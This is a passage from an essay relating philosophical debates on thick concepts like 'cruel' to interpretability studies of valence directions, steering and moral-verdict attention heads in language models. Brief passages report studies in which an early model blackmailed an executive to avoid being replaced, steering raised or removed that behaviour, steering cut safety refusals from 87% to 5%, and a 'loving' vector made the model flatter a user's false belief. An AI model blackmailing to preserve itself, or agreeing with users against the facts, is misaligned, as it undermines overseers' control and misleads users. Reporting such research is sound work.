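Researchers could balance the examples, but they would have to decide what counts as balanced. They would also have to choose an inner product, because the definition allows only rotations. Changing (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns the rectangle formed by the four words into a slanted parallelogram. The additive model still fits exactly, but no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

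### Selective intervention

If v is a separate component, researchers should be able to change it without changing the description. Park and colleagues prove that adding the vector for one concept to the final hidden state changes the probability of that concept in the next word, but not the probability of any causally separable concept. They tested this with prompts like "Long live the". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" overtook "king", which eventually dropped out of the five likeliest words. The choice between "King" and "king" hardly changed, because the vector concerned gender and not capitalization.

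For a thick concept, researchers might take the sentence "Going back into the burning house was reckless" and add v at the word "reckless". They would then ask the model whether the person took a risk, how large it was, whether she knew about it, and whether she acted well. The intervention is selective if only the last answer changes.

The theorem assumes that the two concepts can vary freely, so it can't show that description and evaluation vary freely. The experiment can provide evidence, but only about the side effects that researchers measure. For example, adding v might make the model judge everything more favourably, which researchers would detect only by asking about an unrelated act in the same passage. Success at a late layer also wouldn't show that *reckless* has two parts. The model may represent recklessness as a single concept early on and add disapproval later, in which case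 the intervention changes the reaction and not the concept. To show that the concept itself has two parts, the same vector would have to work at the layers where the model is still computing whether the act was reckless.

### No interaction in a crossed design

The remaining test arranges the words in a grid, with descriptions as rows and good or bad as columns, and splits the average hidden state in each cell into four terms:

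M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what row i adds, β(c) is what column c adds, and γ(i, c) is the interaction, the part specific to that combination of row and column. If evaluation works the same way for every description, the interaction is zero. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers (2026)* measures the interaction as a share of the variance between cells.

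The interaction's share of the total variation can be misleading. In the entangled network, the variation between the four words has a sum of squares of 14, of which description accounts for 10, evaluation for 2 and the interaction for 2. The interaction is only 14% of the total, but it is as large as the whole evaluative effect, and it comes from two difference vectors at right angles. Researchers should compare the interaction with the evaluation, not with the total.

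Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied the same method to grammar. They took 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and tested whether the hidden state for "walk" as a verb is just a "walk" part plus a verb part. Across six language models, the interaction between word and part of speech made up 10% to 25% of the structure, and the shared difference between nouns and verbs only 4% to 8%. They then removed the word's own part and the shared noun–verb direction, and trained a probe on what remained. In the largest model of each family, the probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy. If thick words behaved similarly, deleting a shared evaluative direction would leave enough information for later layers to tell "thrifty" from "stingy".

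However, a non-zero interaction doesn't establish entanglement, because a network's nonlinearity can produce one by itself and noise can add to it. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. When they built in no interaction, the networks with a nonlinear step still had a small but detectable one in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent two timers at once and found that the interaction averaged 10.1% of the variance. Artificial data that was exactly additive gave 5.2%, and shuffled labels gave about 50%. The additive model also predicted new documents slightly better than a model with a separate average for every combination, explaining 81.0% of the variance against 78.2%. A study of thick words would need these baselines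 too, especially since many of the words are rare.

Researchers can combine interventions in the same way. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switched one general and two more specialised sets of components on and off in every combination. Allowing for interactions raised the explained variance only from 57.2% to 57.8%. Researchers studying thick concepts could ablate a supposed evaluative component and a supposed descriptive one, separately and together, to see whether the effects add up.

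A crossed design can also fail when the equation holds. Suppose "courageous" were (1, 3) and "reckless" (1, −3) in the separable network. The differences would be parallel, (0, 6) for risk and (0, 2) for money, so the equation would hold with a larger e for the risk words. But because the grid has only two columns, good and bad, the difference in strength would appear as an interaction. Real words also differ in strength (*cruel* is much harsher than *rude*), so researchers would need to include several degrees of evaluation or check the direction of the interaction as well as its size.

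### Are thrifty and stingy a matched pair?

So far the example has assumed that "thrifty" and "stingy" share a description. Willemsen and Reuter introduce thick terms with a similar assumption about "courageous" and "reckless". They write that both words ascribe a willingness to take risks but evaluate it differently. Inseparabilists think neither word contains a description that could also occur in the other, so they can object that the experimenter assumed separability when she chose the pairs.

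Some separabilists should object too. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a courageous act accepts harm for the sake of a greater good, which a reckless act presumably doesn't do, so the two words differ in description as well as in overall verdict. A thrifty person avoids waste, whereas a stingy one keeps money from people she should share it with, and somebody could do both.

A failed test is therefore ambiguous. A separabilist can say that the difference (2, 0) in the entangled network is about whether the risk was worth taking, which belongs to the description. But if (0, 1) is still the evaluative direction, "reckless" has the same positive value on it as "courageous", and she has to explain why that direction encodes the evaluation of stinginess but not that of recklessness.

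In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to split each word's vector into a denotation, what the word refers to, and a connotation. They used political terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax", which name the same tax. Terms for the same thing moved closer together in the denotation space and further apart in the connotation space. The method relies on pairs that share a denotation, which is easy to check for a tax. Such terms resemble Hare's simplest cases, in which a description settles what the word applies to. *Cruel* is harder because English has no obvious word for inflicting suffering out of indifference that expresses approval of it, so half of its row in the grid is empty.

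Researchers could keep the word the same and vary whether it is used as praise or criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Blackburn's example of "frugal", which is usually praise but is a criticism of someone whose main job is providing hospitality. Comparing the two uses would parallel the grammar study's comparison of "walk" as a noun and as a verb. However, the criticism may come from what the speaker means on that occasion and not from the word's meaning, so the resulting vector might represent only the speaker's attitude.

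Another option is to grade how closely pairs match instead of sorting them into matched and unmatched. Annotators who didn't know the study's purpose could rate how much the two words in each pair differ in what they describe. If separability is right, the leftover r should shrink as the descriptions get closer. An inseparabilist would expect it to level off well above the baseline, although she could still question what the annotators were rating.

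### What each account predicts

Philosophers proposed their accounts for concepts rather than vectors, so the predictions below assume that a network's hidden states mirror the structure of the concept it has learned. Given that assumption, Hare's account makes the boldest predictions. It holds that the description alone determines which acts are cruel, so researchers should be able to reverse the model's evaluation of cruelty and find that it still calls the same acts cruel.

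Burton is also a separabilist, but he shouldn't expect a simple sum. Adding a vector for suffering to a vector for badness gives the same result for a torturer as for a dentist who hurts a patient and overcharges her. A network that followed Burton's analysis would also need to record that the torturer's act is bad because of the suffering, and this would appear in r. A moderate interaction is therefore evidence against Hare but not against separability.

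Elstein and Hurka argue that the description in "cruel" contains its own evaluation, since a cruel person inflicts an evil. If the network stored both this evaluation and the evaluation of the act along v, adding v might make it represent the suffering as a benefit to the victim and the act as good. Intervening on v would then change the description, even though the two evaluations are separate parts of the concept.

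| Account | Shared vector | Independence | Selective intervention | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes | Yes, in balanced examples | Yes, and the same acts still count as cruel | None |
| Väyrynen | Yes, for the overall verdict | Yes, in balanced examples | Yes, and any evaluation within the description remains | None |
| Blackburn | Yes | No, because attitudes depend on the case | Partly, since the word would apply to different things | Some |
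| Burton | Yes | Yes, in balanced examples | Partly, since the act causes suffering but stops being cruel | Some |
| Elstein and Hurka | Roughly | No, because the description is partly evaluative | Partly, and it may change what counts as a harm | Some |
| Kyle | Yes | No, because the rest only fills out the thin concept | Partly, since what remains doesn't pick out a kind of act | Some |
| Harcourt and Thomas | Only a common lean towards *bad* | No | No, since nothing of cruelty remains without badness | Large |
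| Williams, Dancy, Kirchin and Roberts | Not within the concept | No | No, though a separate judgment of badness might change | Large |

Väyrynen's row matches Hare's because none of the four tests can distinguish a verdict that belongs to a word's meaning from one that belongs to its use. Harcourt and Thomas's row follows from their comparison of thick concepts with colour. A network might well have a direction that separates colour words from other words, but subtracting it from *red* wouldn't leave a useful remainder.

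The last row is the easiest to misread. On Roberts's view, calling an act brutal evaluates it without judging it bad. A network that fitted this view could represent badness in a separate direction. If researchers deleted that direction, the model might still apply "brutal" exactly as before, which Hare also predicts. To tell the two views apart, they could ask the altered model to choose between a brutal way of reaching some goal and a gentler, slower one. If Hare is right, only a description is left, and it should have no bearing on the choice. If Dancy is right that the concept is practically relevant in itself, the model should still count the brutality against the first option.

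## Do language models have a general sense of good and bad that can be changed on its own?

To remove the evaluation from *cruel*, a researcher needs to know which direction represents it. Most researchers looking for such a direction have studied valence, because pleasant and unpleasant texts are easy to collect. Their experiments concern emotions, good and bad news, and the tone of tweets and film reviews. Only one study included thick concepts, on a scale from kind to cruel. The experiments can show whether language models have a general positive–negative direction that might serve as the *v* in the equation for a separable concept.

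In 2023 Curt Tigges and colleagues found that language models represent sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, roughly along a single direction in their hidden states. They also found that shifting the hidden states along this direction changes the output. Later studies have mostly examined how much this direction leaves out.

### Valence among words and emotions

Even the vectors that a model assigns to words before it considers context contain some information about valence. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 vocabulary entries of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, into 200 clusters of similar vectors. One cluster centred on *horrible*, *bizarre*, *ridiculous*, *disgusting* and *terrible*, and another on *incredible*, *fantastic* and *remarkable*. A third contained *sadness*, *anxiety* and *excitement*, so a shared subject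 can outweigh a difference in valence.

The most detailed evidence concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,200 stories for each emotion, twelve on each of a hundred topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over the stories from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The direction for "afraid" therefore represents how stories about fear differ from emotional stories in general.

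The team then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the 171 vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence, and the second at 0.66 with arousal, which is how calm or excited an emotion is.

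These results didn't surprise the researchers, who expected that a much simpler model applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure. The component that tracks valence accounts for only 26% of the variation among the emotions, and the model still has to distinguish unpleasant emotions such as fear and grief from each other.

A further check suggests that the vectors respond to the situation, not only to cheerful or gloomy words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at the dangerous dose, although the user sounded just as happy. All of this evidence concerns emotion concepts. *Hostile*, one of the 171, might count as thick when applied to someone's conduct,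 but its vector comes from stories in which a character feels hostile, and those stories needn't contain a judgment that anyone behaved badly.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in open models using a different method. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, and kept the hidden states for the comments each model labelled correctly (about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral). For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions the probe often confused counted as close. They then used these distances to draw a map of the emotions, as one could map a country's towns from the distances between them.

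They then rotated and scaled the map to fit people's ratings of the same emotion words. As a control, they shuffled the labels 2,000 times and refitted the map each time. The real labels fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, and they found a similar structure in the much larger LLaMA-3-70B. The emotions lay roughly on a V, with neutral near the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. People's ratings have this shape too, since strong feelings of either kind tend to be agitated. A straight line therefore only approximates how these models arrange emotions, though Choi and Weber think the approximation is good locally. The map may also be tidier than it would be for ordinary text, because they kept only comments that the models had labelled correctly.

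In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the valence and arousal axes from Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In each model, they computed a vector for each of 27 emotions by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for comments that express the emotion. They also had each model rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, then looked for the directions along which the vectors best reproduced the ratings. The match was 0.96 or 0.97 for valence and between 0.79 and 0.87 for arousal.

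Since 27 data points are easy to fit, a better test is whether the axes work on other words. The researchers compared people's ratings of 44,728 English words with the words' positions on each axis. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. This difference is reasonable, because most people can say whether "funeral" is pleasant without knowing the occasion, but how exciting a word is depends more on context.

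### One axis or two?

The equation for a separable concept uses the same vector v for good and bad, with opposite signs. *Negative Before Positive* challenges this assumption. Its author, Sohan Venkatesh, wrote 100 sets of three prompts in which, for example, someone is accepted into a PhD programme, is rejected from it, or receives an email about it. He used activation patching on three small models (Llama-3.2-1B and two versions of Qwen2.5) to find the layer where replacing the neutral prompt's hidden state with that of the good or bad prompt most changed the next word. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and good news 53% to 66%. Venkatesh concludes that the two are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis.

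His score for the next word compares the probability of words like "congratulations" and "happy" with that of words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Most words in the second group are neutral, so a low score may mean only that a congratulatory reply is unlikely. Two other word lists, one including "failed" and "rejected", gave similar but not identical rankings of the prompts.

The three prompts in a set share a topic, so if a model reacted only to the topic, such as a PhD programme, good and bad news should shift the score in the same direction. In 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets, depending on the model, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance level of 50%. But if the directions of the two shifts were random and independent, this pattern would appear only 25% of the time, so his evidence that the models track valence is stronger than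 he suggests.

The evidence for two separate axes is weaker. Venkatesh notes that a word like "rejected" may be enough to identify bad news, while good news may need more context. The difference in depth would then reflect how soon the model can recognise each kind of news, and the model could still store the result along one direction. His steering results are also consistent with a single direction. When he added the good-news direction to the hidden states of 50 neutral prompts, the score rose for 92% to 100% of them, and when he subtracted it, the score fell for 70% to 84%. The direction he derived from bad news gave inconsistent results across the models.

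Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the difference between positive and negative texts lies along one direction. They had GPT-4o write 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and either tells everyone properly or leaves people waiting. GPT-4o then retold each event in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children, which made 3,536 texts. For each matched pair, the researchers subtracted the hidden state of the negative text from that of the positive one. They averaged these differences over one group of events to get a shared direction, then tested it on events outside that group.

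The average differences for the new events lined up closely with the shared direction, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But for a typical individual pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. Averaging over many events cancels whatever is specific to each, so a cosine between averages can make a representation look much simpler than it is.

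The researchers could predict the tone and audience of a new text from what remained better than from data with shuffled labels, so it wasn't just noise. When they erased the three dimensions that best captured tone or audience, only 46% to 64% of this structure survived, whereas erasing three random dimensions left nearly all of it. The difference between good and bad news is therefore not the same in a formal report as in a casual message. In Llama, they could also change the tone of an answer while keeping the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. This is less surprising because they had first removed the sentiment direction from the tone vector.

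The two texts in each pair differ in more than evaluation, so the leftover does not show entanglement. A restaurant that tells its guests about a change has done something different from one that leaves them waiting, and much of the leftover may come from such descriptive differences. The same problem arose with *thrifty* and *stingy*.

### Taking out what isn't valence

A vector found by subtracting averages usually contains more than the intended property. Berg and Kaiser (2026) use a common remedy in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had a model write 56 short passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. They ran the passages through seven open models, averaged each passage's hidden states at the middle layer, and subtracted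 the unpleasant mean from the pleasant mean.

Next, they found the ten directions along which the neutral passages varied most. Whatever varies along them, perhaps topic or length, can't be mainly valence, since none of these passages is meant to have any. If U is the matrix whose rows are these ten directions, each of length one, the valence vector is

v = (I − UᵀU)(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the two means, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula ablates ten directions at once from the raw difference between the means.

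A model can appear to have no general valence direction until the main neutral component is removed. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built a valence direction from eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The raw direction was almost at right angles to the average difference between positive and negative tweets, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.17. Removing the main neutral component raised the cosines to 0.72 and 0.66. The cleaned direction also changed the models' sentiment judgments more than any of 50 random directions did, but the raw direction did not.

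For thick concepts, however, the procedure favors the view that evaluation can be separated from description, because it assumes that the directions along which neutral texts differ carry no evaluation. If a network represented part of the badness of cruelty in the same dimensions it uses for pain or intention, cleaning would delete that part, and the resulting vector would look more separate from the description than the network's own representation was.

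### Changing what a model prefers

Adding a valence vector affects more than how cheerful a text sounds. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded which activity Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They used these choices to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

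They then steered the model with an emotion vector on the words describing half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The 212-point increase is about a quarter of the gap between the scores for the spreadsheets and the fraud. Across 35 emotion vectors, those whose activity had correlated more strongly with the model's preferences also tended to change those preferences more when added (r = 0.85).

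Berg and Kaiser come closer to changing valence alone. In their main test, a model without steering wrote six short descriptions of each of two invented places with meaningless names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the same text through the model, adding the valence vector only at the passages about one zone. With steering off again, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the intermediate results the model had stored for earlier tokens.

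In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model favour the steered zone more. When the model was asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. The researchers also tried three directions with a clear meaning but no particular valence: indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow. These were nearly at right angles to the valence vector and affected the choice less than it did.

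They also tested whether steering had changed what the models remembered of the passages. Most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone word for word about as accurately as before, though Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-24B got worse at high steering strengths. This is roughly what a selective intervention should do, since the preference changed and the remembered description mostly didn't. But Zone K7 is an easy case because it has no character of its own, so nothing in the description could counteract the new valence or change along with it. Repeating a passage is also a weaker test than answering questions about what it implies.

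It isn't clear whether the vector represents a feeling or an evaluation. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test with passages about visits by someone named Maya, and steering these moved the models' own choices just as much (the ratios in three models were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99). Steering also changed the models' predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. The valence seems to attach to the place, much as it would if someone had called the place good.

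The same study shows that a valence direction can exist without guiding choices. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of its training. The valence vector was nearly identical in all of them, but it had little effect on choices until the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Williams and Dancy, who tie evaluative concepts to reasons for acting, might hesitate to call the direction evaluative before that stage.

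### What removing the emotions costs

If sentiment judgments depended entirely on emotion directions, removing those directions should reduce a model to guessing. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing all eight at once, which together span seven dimensions, and asking the two Qwen models to label 600 tweets as positive or negative. Half the tweets were positive and half were negative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

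As a control, the researchers removed seven random dimensions. The emotion dimensions contain much more of the hidden state, however, so removing them disturbs the model more. The researchers therefore also removed only part of the emotion component, just enough to match the size of the change from random removal.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy, 0.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
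| Nothing | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Seven random dimensions | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Part of the emotion component, matched in size | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| The whole emotion component | 77.83% | 77.83% |

Fully removing the emotion directions lowered performance by 9.33 and 9.67 points. At matched size, removing them lowered it by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions. On film reviews, the corresponding differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

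The models evidently make some use of these directions, but they still did far better than chance after the directions were fully removed. This fits the researchers' separate measurement that the emotion dimensions contain only 41% to 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, compared with about 1% for random dimensions. The result concerns general sentiment, but the same problem could arise in an experiment on *cruel*. If a model still applied the word correctly after losing its emotion directions, Hare might take this as a sign that the description is enough to apply the word, but the model could equally be relying on evaluative information that the ablation had missed.

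### What else moves

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest case of a side effect. They made their valence and arousal axes exactly perpendicular, steered Llama along each while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and had a separate program rate the answers on scales from 1 to 5. At full steering strength, the ratings changed as follows.

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
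|---|---|---|
| More positive | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| More negative | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | Negligible | −0.16 |

Researchers can change arousal without changing valence, but changing valence also changes arousal, even though the two directions are orthogonal. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the language itself. People rate very pleasant and very unpleasant texts as more arousing than bland ones, so a model that writes more positively will normally write more excitedly too.

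Steering along the axes also affected behaviour that has no obvious connection with emotion. In the most extreme case, increasing arousal cut the share of requests that Llama refused on one safety benchmark from 87% to 5%, while steering along nine random directions had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because steering changes how likely the model is to use particular words. Refusals usually begin with "sorry" or "can't", which lie in a different region of the valence–arousal plane from "sure".

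In experiments on thick concepts, a model steered towards the positive may therefore stop calling an act "cruel" just because the word is negative, even if its representation of the act hasn't changed. To test whether that representation has changed, researchers would need to ask questions whose possible answers are equally neutral, such as whether the victim was in pain or whether the agent knew it.

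Making a model friendlier sometimes also changes its factual claims. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that people notice coincidences and forget the misses. With the "loving" vector added, it told him that he might be "painting with extraordinary intuition". More generally, adding the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more inclined to agree with users, and subtracting them made it harsher. The "loving" vector contains more than valence, though, so this isn't a clean test of what valence does by itself.

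Another of their experiments shows that an emotion's valence is not enough to predict how steering towards it changes behaviour. In 22% of runs of a test scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering towards "desperate" at moderate strength raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector also reduced blackmail, so negative emotions do not always increase it.

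### Beautiful winters and kind ones

The finding closest to entanglement comes from a study of ordinary adjectives. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful, and found that three dimensions accounted for most of the differences: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in the word vectors of Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

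The study used 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise. To get a direction for each scale, it took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings of them at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, whereas independent scales would have given about 11%. The first component was clearly evaluation, with good–bad contributing most. The second ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", so it was more like vividness than potency. The third was roughly activity.

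Kozlowski and colleagues then moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about another. When they moved "winter" towards *beautiful*, the model became more likely to associate winter with *kind*. They did this for all pairs of scales and found that the side effect grew steadily with the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points.

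This looks like entanglement for three reasons. One of the scales is a pair of thick concepts, the side effects follow the geometry rather than being random interference, and the overlaps between the scales resemble those in people's ratings (r = 0.76). When the researchers separated the scales with a transformation that Park and colleagues use to make unrelated concepts orthogonal, the match with people's ratings fell by about 20%. They infer that the overlap is part of what the words mean, so a model without it would represent them less faithfully.

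But a network in which evaluation is perfectly separable from description could produce the same side effect. Suppose each word vector has three numbers, one for gentleness, one for looks and one for evaluation, and that *kind* minus *cruel* is (3, 0, 1), while *beautiful* minus *ugly* is (0, 3, 1). The cosine between the two differences is 0.1. Adding the second difference to *winter* makes it more beautiful and slightly more kind, because both differences raise evaluation by 1. A researcher who knew the coordinates could add (0, 3, 0) instead, which changes only looks.

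The 20% drop doesn't decide the matter either. Separabilists and inseparabilists agree that calling something beautiful normally praises it, so both should expect a scale without the praise to match people's ratings less well. They disagree about what is left, particularly whether it is still a description that picks out the same things. The transformation also changes every direction in which the word vectors vary, not just evaluation. And the model was asked which word it associates more with "winter", which is a very different task from judging whether somebody acted cruelly.

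### When geometry fails to predict side effects

The link between cosines and side effects is weaker when researchers steer behaviour rather than single words. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as conciseness and thoroughness, in two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered the models along each direction that worked and had another model score the answers for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

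The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several alternative measures explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, but side effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In the smallest Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The one-way effect of valence on arousal is a milder case of this asymmetry.

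Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vector of a single word at the input and asked about that word's associations. Ong and colleagues changed hidden states in the middle of the network throughout whole answers, so later layers had more opportunity to transform the change. An experiment on how a model judges acts would probably be more like Ong and colleagues' study, which is another reason not to assume that directions at right angles are separable.

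The usual control, a comparison with random directions, is also weaker than it looks, because in a space with thousands of dimensions such directions are nearly at right angles to everything of interest. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares one steering vector with 960 other directions, scaled so that all of them disturb the model's output equally. The effect rose by 44 points as the cosine with the original vector went from 0 to 0.30, but by only another 27 points from 0.30 to 1. A direction only partly aligned with the original can therefore have much of its effect. Most of the studies above show that their valence vectors outperform random ones, but this doesn't establish that the vectors represent valence rather than approval, politeness or the readiness to congratulate.

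Even so, different teams found a general valence component in models from several developers, using stories, Reddit comments, news and single words, and changing it shifted what the models wrote and preferred. Valence rarely changes entirely alone, though. Arousal changes with it, and sometimes so does what a model says about the facts. The models also keep enough positive and negative information elsewhere to work fairly well without their emotion directions. On the tests for separability, a shared vector captures valence on average but leaves a large remainder in individual cases, and researchers can change valence selectively when little else depends on it.

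None of these studies tested whether the direction distinguishes what is unpleasant from what is wrong. If a model is steered in the positive direction while it processes the sentence about the burglar and his haul, it might describe a happier burglar or a less serious theft, and only the second would be a change in moral evaluation.

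## Do models judge cruelty with the same machinery as rudeness or bad taste?

The experiments on valence left open whether a model distinguishes an unpleasant event from a wrong act. Studies of how models reach verdicts bear more directly on *cruel*. If evaluation is a separate component, a network could use one mechanism to condemn a cruel act, a rude remark and an ugly mural, and store separately which standard each one violates. If each standard involves its own kind of condemnation, researchers should find a different mechanism in each case.

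The earliest claims concerned morality alone. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in BERT, a language model from 2018, with things people should do towards one end and things they shouldn't towards the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites their work as evidence that models organise moral judgments much as people do. But a direction that puts helping a neighbour above robbing him might also put a fresh loaf above a mouldy one, so it may not be specific to morality. Later studies often left this possibility untested. Liga and colleagues discuss seven that label parts of a model as moral, and only *Tracing Moral Foundations* compares moral content with another kind of norm, social conventions.

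### Finding the heads behind a verdict

If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", the components that produce this answer could be responding to the moral subject, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in 14 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the models had extra training in following instructions.

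They began by looking for attention heads that shift moral verdicts, using activation patching on 73 moral minimal pairs. For each pair, they patched every head in every model, one at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved. They scored the answer as the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on control pairs about things like the weather in Paris. But the control prompts ended in different phrases, such as "is typically", and had different answer words, so the wording could have caused the difference. The researchers then compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. The average effect on the moral pairs was only 1.03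 times the effect on these pairs, down from 2.25 times with the original controls.

To correct for such differences, they turned each head's effect on a pair into a share:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| of all heads

If a head moves the answer by 0.04 on a pair where all the effects add up to 0.4, its share is 10%. The share doesn't depend on how strongly the model reacts to the pair. The researchers then kept the ten heads in each model whose effects were most clearly larger on the original moral pairs than on the controls. If a model has special machinery for moral judgment, these heads are a good place to look for it.

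### Five standards, one set of heads

For the main test, Liga and colleagues started with the 242 new pairs that their five annotators had rated. They kept a pair if at least four of the five chose the intended better version and identified the intended kind of standard, and if the annotators' moral ratings fitted the pair's category. That left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 were about how good a thing is. One etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding him, and one aesthetic pair contrasts trimming the hedges of a historic mansion with hacking them.

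Each phrase followed two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, and ended in either "is morally" or "is". The researchers divided the ten heads' average share on the moral pairs by their average share on the pairs from the other four standards. If the heads specialised in morality, this ratio would be well above 1. Over the 14 models, it was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore matter as much when a model judges a bad host or a badly cut hedge as when it judges someone who mocks a crying child.

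The search may have found the wrong heads, so the researchers chose ten new ones using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They also chose heads using pairs from the other standards. With "morally" in the prompt, each set did slightly better on the kind of pair used to select it. The first favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and the second favoured the other standards by 1.01.

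The models also depend on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the models lost a median of 23% of their preference for the better version of a moral pair with "morally" in the prompt, and 28% for the other standards. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%. The effect didn't depend on the two example sentences, which contain "good" and "bad". When the prompt had only the phrase and the word "is", the models lost 24% on moral pairs and 22% on the others.

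The researchers also tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark they didn't write. Half describe acceptable conduct ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable conduct ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Every model scored the acceptable scenarios higher on the whole. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups by a median of 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The scenarios include cruelty but not rudeness or bad taste, so this test shows only that the heads also matter for moral verdicts on sentences written by other people.

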